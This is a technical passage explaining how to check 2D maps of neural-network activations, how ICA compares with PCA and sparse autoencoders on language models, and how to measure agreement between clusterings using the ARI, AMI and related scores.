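Continuity drops more than trustworthiness, which is typical of a tear. Squashing separate regions together would mainly create false neighbours, which lower trustworthiness. The averages don't show where the errors are, so it helps to colour each point by its own errors. Here, that would highlight the two ends of the line. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) describes software for exploring distortion on t-SNE and UMAP maps in a similar way.

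All four scores use only the order of the distances, which does not change when a constant is added to every squared distance. The blood cells and their impostor would therefore get identical scores for the same map. To find out whether clusters are strong, one has to calculate the silhouette score from the actual distances in the feature space.

However, a low silhouette score does not prove that the clusters are false. For example, suppose two Gaussian clusters in 4,096 dimensions have variance 1 in every dimension and centres 32 apart. Typical distances are 90.5 within a cluster and 96 between clusters, so the silhouette score is only 0.06. But along the line through their centres, the clusters are 32 standard deviations apart and have almost no overlap. The score reflects how much of the total variation the clusters account for, and a feature can matter to a network even if it accounts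 for very little of that variation.

A useful control in such cases is to draw random points from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations and process them in the same way. If their map has equally distinct clusters, the clusters on the original map are not good evidence of groups. The evidence for a group is stronger still if the members of a cluster share a property that was not used to make the map, such as the handles on the bags in one of Hoyt and Owen's clusters.

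Repeating the run with other seeds tests whether the result depends on the starting positions. The runs should start from random positions, because runs that all start from the same PCA layout may agree even where that layout is arbitrary. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters from two runs agree. Choosing the run with the lowest loss is not reliable, since Haridas and Murray observed that a lower loss can go with a worse picture. Clusters that appear in every run may still be weak, because all the runs use the same neighbour probabilities and will exaggerate weak clusters in the same way. Leaving out a random tenth of the activations each time changes the probabilities as well, and can reveal whether a few points determine the layout.

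### The Grand Tour

Another way to check a gap on a t-SNE map is to look for it in linear projections of the activations. Daniel Asimov's Grand Tour, from 1985, animates a sequence of these projections. It smoothly rotates the activations in all d dimensions and plots two of the rotated coordinates. At time t, an activation z appears at the first two entries of z·R(t), where R(t) is the rotation. Given enough time, the tour comes close to every possible two-dimensional linear projection.

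A projection can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. If two groups are separated by a gap in any frame of the tour, they are at least that far apart in the feature space. A gap in a t-SNE map does not guarantee this. A gap in the tour may still be unimportant, because with fewer activations than axes one can usually find a view that separates any two groups, even in pure noise. For 200 equidistant points split at random into two halves, some view shows each half as a single dot, but the dots are only a tenth as far apart as the points are in the feature space. One should therefore compare the gap with typical distances in the feature space.

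*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applied the method to small image classifiers. A network trained on handwritten digits learned to recognize most digits early, but recognized 1 only from the 14th pass through the training data and 7 only from the 21st. These changes were hard to spot on t-SNE and UMAP maps because all the points moved from one pass to the next. Even across passes 30, 31 and 32, when the network had begun to settle, each method produced quite different maps. With a linear projection, the viewer can keep the view fixed while the activations change, so any movement on the screen comes from the network.

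A point's position also has a clear meaning. The network's last layer gives ten probabilities that add up to 1, and each class has a fixed place on the screen. An image appears at the average of these places, weighted by its probabilities, so one with a probability of 0.5 for sandal and 0.5 for trainer lies midway between the two. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger found that sandals, trainers and ankle boots formed a triangle with a mostly empty middle, so when an image was ambiguous, its probability was usually split between only two of these classes. Pullovers, coats and shirts filled their triangle, so the probability was often split among all three. UMAP separated the three kinds of footwear but did not show this difference, and t-SNE split the classes incorrectly.

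These advantages depend on having few dimensions. A random two-dimensional view of ten axes with equal variance captures a fifth of the total variance on average, but with 4,096 axes it captures only 0.05 per cent, and nearly all views look like the same round blob. Specifying a plane through the origin takes 16 numbers in ten dimensions and 8,188 in 4,096 dimensions, so nobody could watch a complete tour of a language model's feature space. The tour also cannot unroll a curved sheet, and viewers have to remember earlier frames to connect them with later ones.

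Li, Zhao and Scheidegger accept that t-SNE and UMAP make better use of two dimensions for finding clusters. They suggest first reducing the activations to a moderate number of dimensions with a nonlinear method, then displaying the result with the Grand Tour. The guarantee about gaps would hold only for the reduced data, because the nonlinear step could itself have created gaps.

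## What does independent component analysis find that PCA does not?

When activations have thousands of dimensions, nearly all of their two-dimensional projections look roughly Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions in which the distribution is non-Gaussian, for example with most values near zero and a few very large ones. PCA measures only the variance in each direction, so it can't distinguish between distributions that have the same variance but different shapes.

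### Sources and mixtures

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA recovers the voices without knowing the weights. In a network, the d numbers in an activation take the place of the microphones. The model is

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_d a_d

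where x is a centred activation, each source sᵢ is a number that varies from one activation to the next, and each aᵢ is a fixed direction. Neither the sources nor the directions are known. ICA assumes only that the sources are independent, so that knowing the value of one says nothing about the others, and that they are not Gaussian.

Doubling a source and halving its direction vector leaves x unchanged, so ICA gives every source a variance of 1 by convention. The sign and order of the sources remain arbitrary.

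### Why removing correlations is not enough

Principal components are uncorrelated, which is a weaker property than independence. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a point that is equally likely to be at (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, yet if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees, to (±0.71, ±0.71), makes the coordinates independent, because the second is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the first is. Both orientations have the same covariance matrix, so PCA cannot distinguish them.

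ICA usually starts by whitening the data, which means computing each activation's coordinates along the principal components and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The whitened coordinates, like the sources, are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the whitened activations are the sources after some unknown rotation (possibly with a reflection). Whitening roughly halves the number of unknowns, from 589,824 to 294,528 in GPT-2 small (d = 768), which is why Hyvärinen and Oja say that it solves half the problem.

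The covariances don't determine the rotation, and Gaussian sources provide no other information about it. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rotation leaves it unchanged. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) cites the general theorem that the directions aᵢ can be identified, up to order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

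### Finding the least Gaussian direction

By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent sources is usually closer to a Gaussian than the sources themselves. A direction that mixes several sources should therefore look more Gaussian than one that isolates a single source. A simple way to measure this is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E denotes the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. A feature that is either on or off, and is on for one token in a hundred, has an excess kurtosis of 95.

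If y = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1, then

kurt(y) = w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(s₂)

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and has two sources with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each source is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise equally likely to be 2 or −2, so its variance is 1 and its excess kurtosis is 4 − 3 = 1. The covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it. The principal components are therefore (1, 1) and (1, −1), which account for 90 and 10 per cent of the variance.

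| Sources (s₁, s₂) | Probability | Activation | Whitened component 1 | Whitened component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.56 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0.09 | (4, 2) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2) | 0.09 | (2, 4) | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| (2, 2) | 0.02 | (6, 6) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0.02 | (2, −2) | 0 | 2.83 |

The remaining four cases are the same with all signs reversed. PCA finds the sum and the difference of the sources, so both principal components are nonzero when only one source is active, and one component is zero when both are active.

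Each whitened component weights the two sources equally, up to sign, so its excess kurtosis is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, the lowest value in any direction. Rotating by 45 degrees gives weights of 1 and 0, which raises the excess kurtosis to its maximum of 1 and makes the new coordinates exactly s₁ and s₂.

FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, finds this rotation in a few steps. It starts from a random direction w of length 1 in the whitened space. If z is a whitened activation and kurtosis is the measure, each step replaces w with

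E[ z (w·z)³ ] − 3w

and rescales the result to length 1. For independent sources, this works out to cubing each source's weight and multiplying it by the source's excess kurtosis, which is 1 here. Starting from weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the smaller to the larger goes from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004, so three steps isolate the first source almost perfectly. A start exactly on a principal component would fail, because equal weights stay equal.

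To find more sources, the algorithm either searches again at right angles to the directions it already has, or updates all directions together and makes them perpendicular after each step. In practice, most users replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as log cosh. A single activation 20 standard deviations from the mean would add 16 to the average fourth power of 10,000 activations, and the search might settle on that outlier.

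### How many activations does the search need?

Even pure noise contains directions that look far from Gaussian if the sample is small. After whitening, an activation's squared length is about d, so its projection onto its own direction is about √d. The fourth power of that projection adds about d²/n to the average over n activations. With d = 768, this gives noise an excess kurtosis of about 59 in that direction for 10,000 activations, but only about 0.6 for a million.

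*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a proof that even purely Gaussian data contain directions along which they look non-Gaussian. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a stronger result for very small samples, which is that with at most d + 1 points in d dimensions, any two-dimensional arrangement of the points can be produced by some projection, up to an affine transformation. High kurtosis is therefore weak evidence of structure unless it also appears in activations that were not used in the search.

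Real sources can be hard to find as well. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) proved in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find a single non-Gaussian direction hidden in d-dimensional Gaussian noise, although other efficient algorithms need only about d². For d = 768, d⁴ is about 350 billion. FastICA did better on patches of photographs, where it made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², probably because images are much further from Gaussian than the synthetic data. Nobody has worked out where language model activations fall between these cases.

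### Edges in photographs, topics in word vectors

On the same image patches, PCA returns waves that extend across the whole patch, while ICA returns short edges, each with its own position and orientation. The edges closely resemble the filters that image networks learn in their first layer. Ricci and colleagues also followed three such networks during training and found that the excess kurtosis of the first layer's responses rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The edge filters appeared over the same period in AlexNet, the network whose filters they inspected.

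*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to word vectors. In one set of 300-dimensional English vectors, many components had an obvious topic. "Ferrari" scored high on one component for cars and another for Italian things. To test this numerically, the researchers took the top five words of each component, added a random intruder word, and measured how clearly it stood out. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older method of rotating components.

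They then ran ICA separately on vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They used translated words to pair each English component with the component in each other language that correlated with it best. Components for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals appeared in all seven. Choosing the best pairs guarantees some agreement, but principal components paired in the same way matched much less closely. ICA components of word vectors also had counterparts in BERT, a language model from 2018, and in several image networks.

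PCA and ICA differ partly because PCA depends on the scale of each axis, while ICA in principle does not. Stretching or mixing the axes in any reversible way changes the directions aᵢ but not the sources, and whitening removes the distortion.

A translation test from English into five European languages supports this. The paired ICA components ranked the right translation first for 19.5 per cent of words, compared with 0.9 per cent for PCA. After the researchers randomly distorted the vectors, ICA scored 18.6 per cent, while a method that learns the best rotation from known translations fell from 85 to 18.7 per cent. On the undistorted vectors, ICA was far behind this supervised method, although Yamagiwa and colleagues call it comparable to such methods. The shared components seem to be real but cover only part of what the languages have in common.

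### An early defeat by sparse autoencoders

Researchers who first applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models used ICA mainly as a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on the very small model Pythia-70M. GPT-4 described each of 150 features per method, based on passages where the feature was active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five SAE features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

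The study presents the averages only as a chart. SAE features scored well above ICA and PCA in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. ICA was the best alternative to SAEs throughout. It used only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly, while the SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million and went through them more than once. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether equal data would have eliminated the difference in scores. Dictionary size probably does not explain the difference, since SAEs with fewer directions than the layer has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones.

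### Making ICA converge on language models

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that this comparison underrated ICA because standard software works poorly on language model activations. They fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations per layer. ICA is appealing partly because it needs less computing power than SAEs. Training the public SAEs for the Gemma 2 family took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

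Massive activations, which can dominate PCA, also disrupt ICA, so Liu and Han first rescaled every activation vector to length 1. Standard FastICA requires every component to have almost stopped changing between steps, so one unstable component can cause the whole layer to be rejected. Liu and Han instead accepted a layer if 95 per cent of its components had converged, and marked the others as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed.

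| Activations used | Original lengths, strict rule | Length 1, strict rule | Original lengths, relaxed rule | Length 1, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the count from 2 to 10. With 100,000, rescaling did not change the count. In the first row, nine layers passed with only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, where ICA can find extreme directions even in noise. A component that has converged may therefore still reflect an accident of the sample.

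If a layer failed even the relaxed rule, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again. Some layers therefore have far fewer components than dimensions.

### What the components respond to

Annotators in the study examined 50 randomly chosen converged components from each model to see whether people could make sense of them. For each component, they read the passages with the strongest responses, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences. One GPT-2 component, labelled "after", scored −22.4 at that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". Replacing "after" with "when" weakened the score to −1.0. The minus sign has no meaning in itself, but the positive and negative ends of a component can need different labels.

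The annotators were highly confident of their label for 127 of the 150 components, and could not interpret eight. Six of those eight had an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2, so ICA had found little unusual about them. A second annotator tested the 127 confident labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

These figures are encouraging but probably too favourable. The second annotator could see the first annotator's label, and both worked for the study. The sample excluded unconverged components. Most importantly, nobody labelled SAE features or principal components by the same procedure, so the 127 cannot show that ICA components are easier to interpret than either.

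Many of the labels are also very simple: over a third of the components responded to particular words, and others to a letter or a punctuation mark. Some were more abstract, such as a Gemma component for referring back to one of two alternatives just mentioned. To measure this range, Liu and Han removed the text preceding a strong response and counted how many tokens they had to restore, up to 11, before the component was prominent again. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 in the three models.

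The formula for kurtosis suggests why. An on-off feature that is active for a share p of tokens has an excess kurtosis of

1 / [p(1 − p)] − 6

which is very large for rare features. The "after" component has a value of 298, about what a feature would have if it were on for one token in 300. At p = 0.21 the formula gives zero, although an on-off feature is nothing like a Gaussian. Ricci and colleagues tested FastICA on a lopsided source whose excess kurtosis was zero, and it found nothing. ICA is therefore good at finding rare, sharply defined patterns and may miss common ones, such as a property of every fifth token.

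A single activation usually combines several components. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a paragraph that used "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverside. Before the first layer, all four had the same components, because the token was the same. By layer 8, the first riverside "bank" had components for water and places, alongside one for finance. The second riverside "bank" kept its financial components even in layer 10, which is understandable because the model had processed only "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank" and not yet the words "of earth".

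### How ICA now compares with PCA and sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. The first measures whether a few features are enough to classify a text, for example as world news or not. It picks the k features that best separate the two groups in training data and trains a classifier on those alone. Across eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA did about as well as the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. This result matters more than the labels because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a component. It also confirms that looking for unusual distributions can be a better way to find useful directions than looking for high variance.

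The second test removes the N features most closely tied to one class of text, then checks whether this hurts a classifier for that class more than classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it at larger N. Removing the same number of features from each method does not remove the same amount of information, because ICA has at most d components, while an SAE may spread the same information over many features. The researchers did not run this test on PCA, and they warn that the test's results can depend on the settings.

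ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar direction in a public SAE. Among the audited components, the median cosine similarity was about 0.43 in all three models, ranging from roughly 0.1 to 0.75. The best match among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.15, so the overlap is not chance. But a cosine of 0.43 means one direction accounts for less than a fifth of the other's squared length. In the examples they checked, the most weakly matched SAE features were inactive where the ICA component responded most strongly.

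The overlap can help check labels. An online catalogue described one Gemma SAE feature as "positive affirmations and encouragement", while the nearest ICA component seemed to concern stories about women. The SAE feature responded at 99.5 to "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese", at 77 to a version about a man, and at 41 to a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games. The catalogue's label is evidently incomplete, but so is "women", because changing the hobbies had a larger effect than changing the sex.

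### Too many features, or features that depend on each other

Even with better convergence, ICA can find at most as many components as there are dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues used SAEs because networks may represent more features than that. Suppose three features have different directions in the same plane. A direction at right angles to one of them ignores that feature but still picks up the other two, so no single direction can isolate any of the three. An SAE can give each feature its own direction and use a threshold to ignore weak responses from the others.

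The assumption of independence can also fail. Weekday features are dependent because a token for "Monday" is not a token for "Tuesday", and the two coordinates of the weekday ring are dependent because they must satisfy the equation of a circle. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction in the plane. The points are therefore far from Gaussian, but kurtosis can't distinguish one pair of axes from another. PCA doesn't determine the axes either, but it tends to list the two coordinates together because they have equal variance. ICA lists its components in no particular order, so the two coordinates could end up hundreds of places apart.

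## How is the agreement between two groupings measured?

Clustering algorithms number their clusters arbitrarily, just as ICA orders its components arbitrarily. Cluster 3 in one run may contain the same activations as cluster 7 in the next, so comparing cluster numbers directly doesn't show whether the two groupings agree.

Researchers have several reasons to measure how well two partitions of the same points agree. They may want to know whether clusters of activations match a set of labels, such as kinds of clothing. They may cluster the same inputs at two layers, or in two networks that started from different random seeds, to see whether the groups stay the same. Or they may compare the clusters on a t-SNE map with clusters found in all d dimensions, to check whether the map has split or merged any groups.

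### Counting pairs

In 1971, William Rand proposed comparing two partitions by looking at pairs of points. The partitions agree about a pair if both put the two points in the same cluster, or if both put them in different clusters. The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the partitions agree.

Suppose partition U divides six points into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, while partition V divides them into {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Six points form 15 pairs:

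| | Together in V | Apart in V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in U | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Apart in U | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The partitions agree on 2 + 8 = 10 pairs, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67.

Most of this agreement comes from pairs that are apart in both partitions, and with more clusters such pairs dominate completely. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, give an approximation for two random partitions of many points into K and L clusters. Their expected Rand index is

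1/(KL) + (1 − 1/K)(1 − 1/L)

which is 0.82 for ten clusters each and 0.98 for a hundred each. A Rand index of 0.98 can therefore be pure chance.

### Correcting for chance

The adjusted Rand index (ARI), which Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie introduced in 1985, compares the agreement between two groupings, U and V, with the agreement expected between random groupings that have the same cluster sizes. The calculation starts from a contingency table, which lists how many points each cluster of U shares with each cluster of V.

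| | {1,2} | {3,4} | {5,6} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| {4,5,6} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A group of m points contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Let T be the number of pairs that share a cell of the table, P the number that share a row, Q the number that share a column, and N the total number of pairs. The Rand index is (N + 2T − P − Q)/N. Here T = 2, P = 6, Q = 3 and N = 15.

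Now keep U as it is and deal the points at random into the clusters of V, without changing the clusters' sizes. Any given pair then has a chance of Q/N of ending up together in V. Since P pairs are together in U, the expected number that are together in both is PQ/N, or 6 × 3/15 = 1.2. The other quantities don't change. The Rand index would be 1 if T were (P + Q)/2, so this serves as the maximum, and

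ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ( (P + Q)/2 − PQ/N ) = (2 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2) = 0.24

The example is small enough to list every possible shuffle. In 60 per cent of them, two of V's clusters lie inside clusters of U and one straddles the boundary, which gives T = 2 and an ARI of 0.24. In the other 40 per cent, all three straddle it, which gives T = 0 and an ARI of −0.36. The average ARI over all shuffles is exactly zero. An ARI of 0.24 is no evidence of a relationship here, because most random shuffles give the same value.

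### Scores below zero

A negative ARI means that the partitions have fewer pairs in common than random ones would on average. *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (Chacón and Rastrojo, 2020) proves that the score cannot fall below −1/2, a value it reaches when three points are grouped as {1,2},{3} and {1,3},{2}. For two partitions with r clusters each, the minimum is −r/(3r − 2), which approaches −1/3 as r grows.

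These minima occur with very few points (2r − 1). In larger data sets, negative scores are usually closer to zero. Suppose two runs each divide 1,000 activations into clusters of 900 and 100, and the two small clusters share no members, although chance would give them about ten in common. The ARI is −0.08, while the Rand index is 0.68. If two partitions each split n points into equal halves, and each half of one is divided equally between the halves of the other, the ARI is −1/(n − 2), or −0.001 for 1,000 points. The score is undefined if both partitions consist of a single cluster.

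### When one grouping is finer than the other

A network may distinguish more kinds of input than the labels do. Suppose the labels define two equal classes, and a clustering algorithm divides the activations into k equal clusters, none of which mixes the classes. With many points, half of all pairs are together in the labels, so P = N/2, and a share 1/k are together in the clusters, so Q = N/k. Every pair that is together in a cluster also shares a label, so T = Q. Dividing everything by N gives

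ARI = ( 1/k − 1/(2k) ) / ( 1/4 + 1/(2k) − 1/(2k) ) = 2/k

With 300 clusters, an activation's cluster perfectly predicts its label, but the ARI is only 0.007, which a reader might mistake for evidence that the clusters and labels are unrelated. For c equal classes and k clusters, the same calculation gives 2(c − 1)/(k + c − 2). Splitting each of ten classes into two equal clusters therefore lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.64.

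The ARI combines two questions that have very different answers in this case. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, show that it is the harmonic mean of two one-directional scores, the adjusted Wallace indices:

clusters to labels: (T/Q − P/N) / (1 − P/N)

labels to clusters: (T/P − Q/N) / (1 − Q/N)

The clusters-to-labels score measures how reliably two points in the same cluster share a label, and is 1 for the 300 clusters. The labels-to-clusters score measures how reliably two points with the same label share a cluster, and is 1/299. Reporting both would show that the clusters subdivide the classes.

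An index can also be designed to ignore differences in how finely two partitions divide the data. *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) describes a hierarchical ARI that uses the smaller of P and Q as the maximum instead of their average, so it equals 1 whenever one partition is a subdivision of the other. But very small clusters can score highly too easily. If an algorithm merely paired each activation with a close neighbour, most pairs would probably share a label, so the score means little without the number of clusters.

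### Scores based on information

Other scores use entropy, which also defines the perplexity setting in t-SNE. For the entropy H(U) of a partition, the probabilities are the shares of points in its clusters. Using the shares in the cells of the contingency table instead gives the joint entropy H(U,V). The mutual information of the two partitions is

MI = H(U) + H(V) − H(U,V)

It is the average amount that knowing a point's cluster in one partition reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. Like the Rand index, it tends to be higher when there are more clusters, even random ones. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) removes this effect in the same way as the ARI:

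AMI = (MI − expected MI) / ( ½[H(U) + H(V)] − expected MI )

In the six-point example, MI is 0.462 (using natural logarithms), its expected value under shuffling is 0.277, and the average entropy is 0.896. The AMI is therefore 0.30.

Variation of information (VI) instead adds up the uncertainty that remains about each partition when the other is known. It equals H(U) + H(V) − 2·MI, so it is 0 for identical partitions, and higher values mean less agreement.

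The Fowlkes-Mallows index is also based on counting pairs. It is T/√(PQ), where T is the number of pairs grouped together in both partitions, and P and Q are the numbers grouped together in the first and in the second. This is the geometric mean of the shares T/P and T/Q. The index ignores pairs that are apart in both partitions, so having many clusters doesn't by itself push it toward 1. But it isn't corrected for chance, and two random divisions into equal halves score about 0.5.

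| Score | Six points | Two classes in 300 pure clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| ARI | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| Fowlkes-Mallows index | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| AMI | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| VI (0 is best) | 0.87 | 5.01 |

AMI penalizes the extra detail far less than ARI does because entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of clusters. The result also depends on which maximum the formula uses. Gates and Ahn list several in use. With the smaller of the two entropies instead of their average, the 300 clusters would have an AMI of 1. Papers that report AMI should therefore state which maximum they used.

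*Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) notes that many pair-counting scores become similar or identical after correction for chance, and that correcting the variation of information (VI) gives the adjusted mutual information (AMI).

### Which score suits which data?

Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the reference partition has large clusters of equal size, and AMI when the sizes are unequal and some clusters are small. They illustrate the difference with three classes of 50 points and two attempts to recover them. The first attempt gets one class exactly right but makes twelve errors, swapping six points each way between the other two classes. The second makes ten errors, with a few in every class. ARI is higher for the second attempt, which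 has fewer errors (0.81 against 0.79), while AMI is higher for the first, which has a pure cluster (0.77 against 0.74).

The ARI gives small clusters little weight because it counts pairs, and a cluster twice as large contains about four times as many. Warrens and van der Hoef give an example with two clusters of 20 points and two of 8. The ARI is 0.90 when the partitions agree perfectly on the large clusters and completely mix up the small ones, but only 0.36 when they agree on the small clusters and mix up the large ones. They recommend reporting a separate score for every cluster, or at least the distribution of these scores. Separate scores would matter for a network that recognizes a rare kind of input, since the overall ARI might hardly change if the cluster for that input disappeared.

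The choice of score can change which clustering looks best. Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 data sets and compared the results with reference labels. When two algorithms were compared on the same data, the ARI and VI gave the better score to different algorithms in 37.6 per cent of cases.

They also tested two algorithms that grouped articles by event for a large news service. One algorithm scored higher on AMI (0.78 against 0.75), while the other did better on ARI (0.62 against 0.60) and VI. In a live experiment, users preferred the algorithm with the higher ARI. News events presumably form many small groups of unequal size, the case for which Romano and colleagues recommend AMI, so their guideline is not a safe rule. However, this was a single comparison, and the differences in score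 were small.

VI has an advantage when a study needs real distances, because it satisfies the triangle inequality. If human labels only approximate the true groups, a clustering's VI from the truth is at most its VI from the labels plus the labels' VI from the truth. Neither the ARI nor the AMI gives such a bound. But VI can be as large as log n, so its values are hard to compare between data sets of different sizes.

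The Fowlkes-Mallows index was designed to compare two hierarchical clusterings, both cut into the same number of clusters for each comparison. Outside that setting, it has the drawback of not being corrected for chance. Gösgens and colleagues favour a less common score, the correlation between two binary lists, one per partition, that mark which pairs of items share a cluster. This score is the geometric mean of the two adjusted Wallace indices, so it resembles a Fowlkes-Mallows index corrected for chance.

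Pair-counting scores are quick to compute even on large data sets, but the expected value in AMI is slow to calculate when there are many small clusters. *FastAMI* (2023) estimates that value from random samples.

### Which random groupings count as chance?

The ARI's correction assumes that cluster sizes are fixed, but few clustering algorithms fix them. K-means, for example, fixes only the number of clusters. When Gates and Ahn ran it 400 times on 1,797 handwritten digits, almost every run produced a different set of cluster sizes.

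They therefore derived corrections for other random models. One draws a partition at random from all those with the right number of clusters, and another draws from all possible partitions. If one of the two partitions is a fixed set of labels, they recommend randomizing only the other. The six points can be split into three clusters in 90 ways, and any given pair is together in 25 of them. The chance that a pair is together in V therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and the adjusted score rises from 0.24 to 0.27.

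The effect is much larger for lopsided clusters. Suppose there are three equal classes, and an algorithm asked for three clusters puts nearly all the points in one. The ordinary ARI is about 0, because random partitions with the same lopsided sizes agree with the classes about as well. If the random partitions only have to have three clusters, the score is about −0.5, because their clusters are typically similar in size and they agree with the classes on more pairs than the algorithm's partition does.

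Gates and Ahn found such reversals when they applied hierarchical clustering to 35 studies of gene activity in cancer. In seven of these, the clusters matched the known groups better than chance according to the ordinary ARI, but worse than chance when the random baseline fixed only the number of clusters. In three others, the reverse was true.

No random model is right for every purpose. *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index A multinomial story* argues that fixing the group sizes ignores the randomness of the sample, and proposes a correction that accounts for it. Lippitt and colleagues warn that a correction can fail badly if the random model depends on the observed data in the wrong way. In one of their examples, the corrected score can never be positive, although it was meant to average zero. The ordinary ARI averages zero under its own random model, so it is a reasonable default as long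 as readers know how that model defines "chance".

### Points without a cluster

Some algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, leave points in sparse regions unassigned, so the result is not a partition. Before calculating an ARI, researchers have to decide whether to treat these points as one extra cluster, make each its own cluster, or leave them out.

Suppose there are 1,000 activations in two classes of 500. An algorithm finds one cluster of 50 within each class and leaves the other 900 activations unassigned. A second run leaves the same 900 unassigned but regroups the remaining 100 into two new clusters, each with 25 activations from each old cluster.

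| Treatment of the 900 | ARI of clusters and labels | ARI of the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| One extra cluster | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A cluster each | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Left out | 1.00 | −0.01 |

Depending on how unassigned points are treated, the clusters match the labels perfectly or hardly at all, and the two runs look nearly identical or unrelated. Leaving these points out seems clearest for judging whether the clusters themselves are right, but the share left out must then be reported with the score.

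*Enhanced Spatial Clustering of Single-Molecule Localizations with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports this problem in microscope data with many background points. In one example, a method found the correct number of clusters, 20, but assigned a fifth of the background to them and missed a tenth of the points that belonged in them. The ordinary ARI was 0.62, but the ARI for the clustered points alone was 0.80, because much of the error was in separating clusters from background.

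The ARI compares partitions, so it doesn't apply when groups overlap. A sparse autoencoder usually describes an activation with several features at once, so grouping activations by their active features produces overlapping groups. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) proposes a score that also covers overlapping and hierarchical groupings.

### Thresholds, tests and margins of error

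No fixed ARI value, such as 0.8, reliably marks good agreement. A grouping can score 0.90 even when two small clusters are completely mixed up, and a grouping into 300 pure clusters can score 0.007. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) makes the general point that such scores are not an absolute measure of quality, since each rests on its own assumptions about the task. A score is more informative when compared with the scores of relevant alternatives on the same data, such as clusters of the raw inputs or of an untrained network's activations.

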